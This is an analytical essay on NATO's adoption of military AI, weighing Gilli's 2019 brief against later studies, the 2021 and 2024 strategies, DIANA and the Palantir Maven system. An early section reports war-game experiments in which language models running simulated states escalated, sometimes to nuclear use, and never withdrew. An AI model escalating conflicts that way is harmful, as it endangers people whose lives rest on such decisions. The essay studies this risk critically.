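Software might also contribute to a war without any autonomous weapon. Erskine and Miller are concerned with decision-support systems, which sort information or propose options while a person decides. Intelligence services already use AI in their analysis, and a consultancy called Rhombus Power has reportedly tested it for predicting military aggression. Erskine and Miller consider more direct use in decisions about going to war "imminent and inevitable", a stronger claim than their mostly indirect evidence supports. They worry about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output. Suppose a system gives an 80 per cent chance that a neighbour's military exercise is cover for an invasion. There are only hours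 to decide, nobody in the room can check how the system reached the figure, and a leader who wrongly ignores the warning will be blamed for it. That leader could make a bad decision even if none of Gilli's conditions held.

He could fairly answer that leaders have always misread their enemies, even without software, and that good analysis might prevent some wars. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how five language models behave in simulated crises. The models ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peaceful diplomacy to nuclear attack, in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start. All five models showed some escalation, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

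In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure.

These results are alarming, but they are only modest evidence about real crises. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the outcome may depend heavily on how the researcher describes the crisis and which actions the models can choose. Developers have also released stronger models since. Most importantly, the models in both experiments made the decisions themselves, whereas a decision-support system would advise people whose own cities are at risk. Neither experiment measured how often such people would take the advice, and the case against Gilli depends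 on that.

Kunertova (2026) reports on a closed workshop in Washington where experts considered a fast and deadly attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. The study, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, was written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. The experts ranked seven responses by how likely each was to escalate the conflict. Most wanted to begin with diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons. They thought a nuclear weapon designed to burn out the drones' electronics was the least likely response and the most escalatory, and agreed that its use over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

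The workshop supported Gilli in one respect. The experts didn't think that using AI made an attack more escalatory. They cared about the target, the damage and the casualties, and they found enemy troops nearby more provocative than a swarm of AI drones. Kunertova also thinks the most plausible future is one in which AI gives real advantages without making adversaries feel much more threatened.

But she also concludes that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity can make inadvertent escalation more likely. Leaders who are short of time may rely on outputs that an enemy has corrupted, or be unable to tell an attack from a malfunction. If an autonomous drone crosses a border and kills someone, the government there has to guess whether its neighbour ordered the strike, lost control of the drone or was hacked. The experts judged people to be the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of the data,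 the algorithms and the computing power.

The workshop recorded what a group of experts in Washington expected, which may be a poor guide to what leaders in Moscow would do. Real near-misses would be better evidence, but governments tend to keep them secret for decades. Researchers could instead put serving officers and officials through the same simulated crisis with and without decision-support software, and include some runs in which the software gives wrong answers with high stated confidence.

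## How NATO should adapt, and what it has done

Gilli ends the brief with three reasons for starting NATO-mation. First, the Alliance can keep its military superiority by improving its existing technology and industry. Second, it can start early on the complements that AI will need, where he expects problems ranging from weak infrastructure to a shortage of talent. Third, it can apply its values.

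Gilli names no institution to lead the work, so his paragraph is closer to a statement of purpose than a plan. It is also in slight tension with his warning that investing heavily in a fast-spreading technology may subsidise rivals.

The two positions fit together if most of the money goes into complements. Suppose Italy pays for an image-recognition program and trains 200 analysts to work with it. A rival may steal the program or buy something similar, but it can't copy the analysts. On this reading, NATO should mostly buy software that companies have already developed and put its own effort into people, networks and data. Gilli doesn't say this explicitly, and he also wants investment in "all the underlying technologies", which counts against this reading. An alliance has less to fear from imitation than a single country does, since some of the imitators will be its own members.

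### The 2020 study and the 2021 report

Gilli returned to the subject in *NATO-Mation*, a December 2020 study he wrote with Mauro Gilli, Ann-Sophie Leonard and Zoe Stanley-Lockman. General André Lanata, who then led Allied Command Transformation, wrote the foreword and said the study would inform a NATO AI strategy.

Lanata borrowed the study's phrase "protected and nurtured" to describe how innovators worked in a new branch of his command. He also linked the study's "3S" strategy to the command's motto, which begins "Start Small, Think Big, and Scale Up". This means trying software on a narrow task and extending it if it works. For instance, one of his laboratories was testing whether AI could search public data for information that would help intelligence staff assess the risks in a target area. Lanata wanted to use the same working methods across NATO, and noted that he had repeatedly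 asked for proper funding.

His priorities differed slightly from those of the 2019 brief. He called ethical reflection essential but told political leaders that it must not slow research down, whereas Gilli had given NATO's values as one of his three reasons for acting.

Gilli's next contribution mostly records other people's views. It summarises one working group's discussion at an online conference held in November 2020 by Allied Command Transformation, the University of Bologna and the Italian institute IAI, and it appears in Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro's *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The group discussed subjects missing from the brief. Some participants thought the consensus rule would force NATO to adapt gradually, however fast the technology moved. The group also thought it unlikely that AI would soon make decisions for the North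 Atlantic Council. Machine learning predicts well when it has plenty of data, but political decisions often rest on judgement that is hard to turn into data.

Data rules were a more immediate problem, because allies differ on privacy, sharing and who controls data. If one ally's law forbids it to release the drone footage that another ally's software needs, the two will struggle to use the same system even if both have bought it. Allies also want different things from AI. Some might use it only to make logistics cheaper, while others hope to build it in throughout their forces.

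The group discussed several jobs for NATO. An AI "champion" could help allies adopt the technology, starting with small projects that prove their worth and then moving on to training. The idea came from a recent NATO Defense College report, probably *NATO-Mation*, although that study came out a month after the conference. NATO could also offer cloud computing (storage and processing power used over a network), much as it provides radar surveillance with its AWACS aircraft, a fleet few allies could afford alone. A shared cloud would supply a complement to the algorithms and leave the algorithms themselves to others, which fits the more coherent reading of the brief. But participants raised the shared cloud only as a question, and noted that most decisions on defence belong to national governments.

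One participant warned that Europe has few high-tech companies, and that this could cause tension and a gap in capability with the United States. Some thought a more integrated European defence market would help. That is largely a matter for the European Union, which has more money and staff than NATO and can make law. The group added that a single market isn't always enough to produce a technology giant, and gave Samsung and Nokia as examples. But these examples show that a company can grow without a large home market, which is a different point. (Nokia is also Finnish, not Swedish as the report has it.)

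### How AI could strain an alliance

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had already examined these problems more systematically. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, he compares AI to precision-guided munitions. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many members had few of these weapons and little training with them, so a few allies carried out most of the campaign. If AI becomes as important, members without it will contribute less, and members with it may resent doing the extra work.

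Even if AI spreads as easily as Gilli thought it might, some allies may benefit from it later than others, which is a difficulty for his argument. Christie (2022) agrees that AI spreads quickly and cheaply, but expects states with more resources and better policies to benefit sooner. Even a delay of three or four years could mean that two armies that soon have to fight side by side have systems that don't work together.

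Public opinion may divide the allies too. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. A German government might therefore refuse to let an ally use such weapons from German soil.

Sharing data is harder than sharing ordinary intelligence. Allies usually give each other finished reports that leave out how they obtained the information. An AI system may need the raw images or signals in bulk, and these can reveal exactly how good a country's satellites and sensors are. Pooling data also lets an enemy poison the data of whichever ally has the weakest security, and the errors may then spread to everyone's systems.

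Lin-Greenberg's technical remedy is secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate something together without showing each other their data. Suppose three allies want to know how many missile launchers they have detected in total, and one of them has found five. It splits the five into random numbers that add up to five, such as 12, −9 and 2, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The others do the same with their own counts. Each ally then adds up the numbers it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums add up to the correct total, but no ally has seen another's count. The method would be slower and more expensive for picking out targets in satellite images, which takes far more calculation.

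Lin-Greenberg also worries that if AI speeds up a war, governments will have less time to agree. NATO faced this problem in the 1970s, when improvements in the Warsaw Pact's forces led analysts to cut their estimate of how long it needed to prepare an attack from 30 days to 14. That left the allies four days to deliberate instead of a week. NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures on their own. Lin-Greenberg suggests doing something similar for AI, though he admits that junior commanders might then use force in ways their governments didn't want.

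Such delegation suits missile defence, where a commander only has to decide whether to shoot at something already in flight. It works much less well for vague warnings, such as a program's estimate that enemy troops are about to move. There is also a political risk. Hill (2020) writes in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that allies might see faster action as a way around the North Atlantic Council and the consensus rule, and so turn against military AI. Hill was NATO's legal adviser until February 2020 and knew how sensitive governments are on this point.

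### Principles and start-ups

When Hill wrote, NATO had no agreed policy on AI. It published its first AI strategy in October 2021, with the support of all 30 members at the time. David van Weel, the assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, said NATO usually tries to keep its secrets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Alliance made an exception for the strategy partly to overcome distrust of the technology.

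The strategy has six principles, which CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* lists as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means roughly that people can tell when a system is not working as intended and switch it off. These principles correspond more closely to Gilli's third reason than anything else NATO has done.

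But NATO can't make anyone follow the principles. In *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, Herzog and Kunertova (2024), who interviewed senior officials in Brussels, point out that NATO has neither the mandate nor the capacity to check how members use AI. It has set up a review board to work on a certification standard, but compliance depends on national authorities, and a member that ignored the principles would damage NATO's credibility. The principles may be more useful for attracting companies. When Boston Dynamics and other robot makers pledged in October 2022 not to weaponise their products, NATO officials began to think about how to improve the alliance's reputation in the private sector.

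NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024. DailyAI (2024) reported that the new version treats AI as a general-purpose technology, as Gilli had. It also reported that the new version pays attention to adversaries who use AI, whereas Gilli was relaxed about Russia.

To reach companies that had never worked for the military, the allies agreed in June 2021 to create DIANA, the accelerator where Gilli later became a mentor. NATO sets a problem and start-ups compete to solve it. The winners get grants, advice on defence work, and access to military users and more than 100 test centres. Twenty-three members also agreed to put €1 billion into a NATO Innovation Fund over 15 years, or about €67 million a year.

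These are small sums. When Herzog and Kunertova wrote, DIANA's budget was €50 million, while DARPA, the Pentagon agency on which NATO officials model it, had more than $4 billion. Herzog and Kunertova call DIANA's money "almost symbolic" and doubt that it could keep a start-up with a single product alive. Gilli's warning about subsidising rivals partly justifies this low spending, since private investors already pay for most of the research. It is a weaker justification for the low spending on everything that comes afterwards, because a start-up's software is useful to NATO only if some country's armed forces buy it, connect it to their older equipment and train people to use it.

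NATO soon ran short of talent, as Gilli had predicted. According to Herzog and Kunertova, about a quarter of its personnel helped draw up and carry out a broader technology strategy, also from 2021, and many were learning on the job. NATO filled the gaps with experts from other parts of the organisation, which presumably left those parts short.

In its report for 2021, NATO's outside advisory group of twelve experts on emerging technologies welcomed a common policy on exploiting data. Such a policy can set rules for data that NATO holds, but it doesn't oblige governments to hand over their own.

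### Maven and the question of dependence

The largest change came only in 2026, with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that NATO bought from the American firm Palantir. It combines data from many sources and displays the result to commanders and their staff. It grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google left after its employees protested. According to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November 2026, NATO's version reached initial operating capability earlier that year. Everyone in Allied Command Operations can use it, all 32 members have access, and NATO expects to extend it to the rest of the organisation.

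NATO moved fast by its own standards and even by American ones. *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts security approval at six months for the first stage and a year for the whole process. Approval on American networks can take 18 months.

Probasco, Mayo and Kahn, who wrote the CSET report, think such software can ease some of the oldest problems of fighting in a coalition. Officers have kept track of national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets". A shared system could show a commander within seconds which allies' aircraft have their governments' permission for a particular strike. It could also translate between languages and speed up decisions about which secrets one country may share with another.

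This partly answers Lin-Greenberg's worry about AI "haves" and "have-nots", because small members get a tool they could never have built. NATO did something similar in Afghanistan, where a common computer network connected forces that previously couldn't exchange information. But governments with access to Maven don't have to put their best data into it, and CSET found that the main obstacles to using AI in coalitions are political or bureaucratic.

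Allied Command Operations has introduced a more ambitious AI system than Allied Command Transformation, contrary to one of the fears in the 2021 report. A participant had contrasted the "doers" of Allied Command Operations with the "developers" of Allied Command Transformation, and the group thought the priority given to current operations might hold AI back. Wavell Room, a British military website, describes a group of "digital insurgents" inside Allied Command Operations who push for new technology from below while their commander pushes from above. Allied Command Transformation has been developing office tools such as AI CLAIRE, which searches documents by meaning instead of by exact words.

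Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the Maven rollout, told Forces News that the generals and admirals understand the need for it. He said the resistance comes from his own peers, a "frozen middle" who would rather stick with PowerPoint. David has an interest in sounding optimistic about his own programme, so his complaint about his peers is probably more reliable than his claim about the generals and admirals.

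Training is changing too, as the working group had hoped. High-level wargames used to need more than 500 people to set up and took place every three years, so leaders who took part in one had usually left their posts before the next. NTSA, an American training and simulation association, reports that AI helped organise the Steadfast Deterrence exercise in 2026.

Buying Maven makes NATO dependent on an American company at a time when many Europeans are less sure of American support. Some allied governments face a political backlash over contracts with Palantir and other American firms. CSET adds that Washington's actions against the AI company Anthropic have increased the worry. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and an appeals court upheld the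 designation in September 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A European defence ministry could reasonably conclude that it might lose a supplier because of a dispute in Washington.

Several governments now want "sovereign AI" that they control themselves. This could make each of them safer from a sudden loss of access, but it could also make the Alliance worse at fighting together if France, Germany and Poland end up with systems that can't exchange data. Common standards would limit the damage. NATO has long experience of writing them but can't enforce them, and the European Union controls more of the money and the law. In 2022 the EU's defence agency opened an innovation hub that may duplicate some of NATO's work, and Herzog and Kunertova trace much of the two organisations' difficulty in sharing intelligence to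 the dispute between Turkey and Cyprus.

Gilli's brief treats the Alliance as a single actor, so it offers little help with this. In late 2026, the more pressing question for many members is how far they can rely on another member's technology.

### How much was Gilli's doing?

Gilli was in touch with the people who shaped NATO's policy. Hill and a colleague from NATO's legal office wrote a chapter for *The Brain and the Processor*, which Gilli edited in 2019. Lanata's foreword shows that he, as head of Allied Command Transformation, took the 2020 study seriously and expected it to feed into the AI strategy.

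NATO had begun much of this work without Gilli, though. Allied Command Transformation held a workshop on disruptive technologies for NATO's ambassadors in March 2018, seven months before he joined the college. NATO had a roadmap for emerging technologies by June 2019, probably too soon for his brief to have prompted it. Its Innovation Board had been presenting papers on the main technologies since 2020, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Innovation as Adaptation*. On 24 November 2020, three weeks before the study came out, NATO (2020) published an article recommending better data policy, flexible hiring and more computing capacity.

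Lanata wrote that many of the study's proposals "closely match" what his command was already doing, and that the study "comes in handy to make our case" for continuing. Gilli and his co-authors seem to have given useful support to officials who already agreed with them, rather than setting the agenda. Their support may have helped in arguments over money.

The link to what NATO did later is weaker still. *Cloudy vision* (Machi, April 2021) reported that NATO was already in a hurry to develop cloud technology that could help set standards for its members. NCIA, NATO's communications agency, has since worked on moving the command structure into the public cloud, but this serves NATO's own headquarters and falls short of the shared service the working group discussed. Maven came from an American programme and is backed by an American commander. David's task force is perhaps the nearest thing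 NATO has to an AI champion, though it promotes one company's product. Early drafts of the 2021 strategy would be the best place to look for Gilli's influence, if NATO ever releases them.
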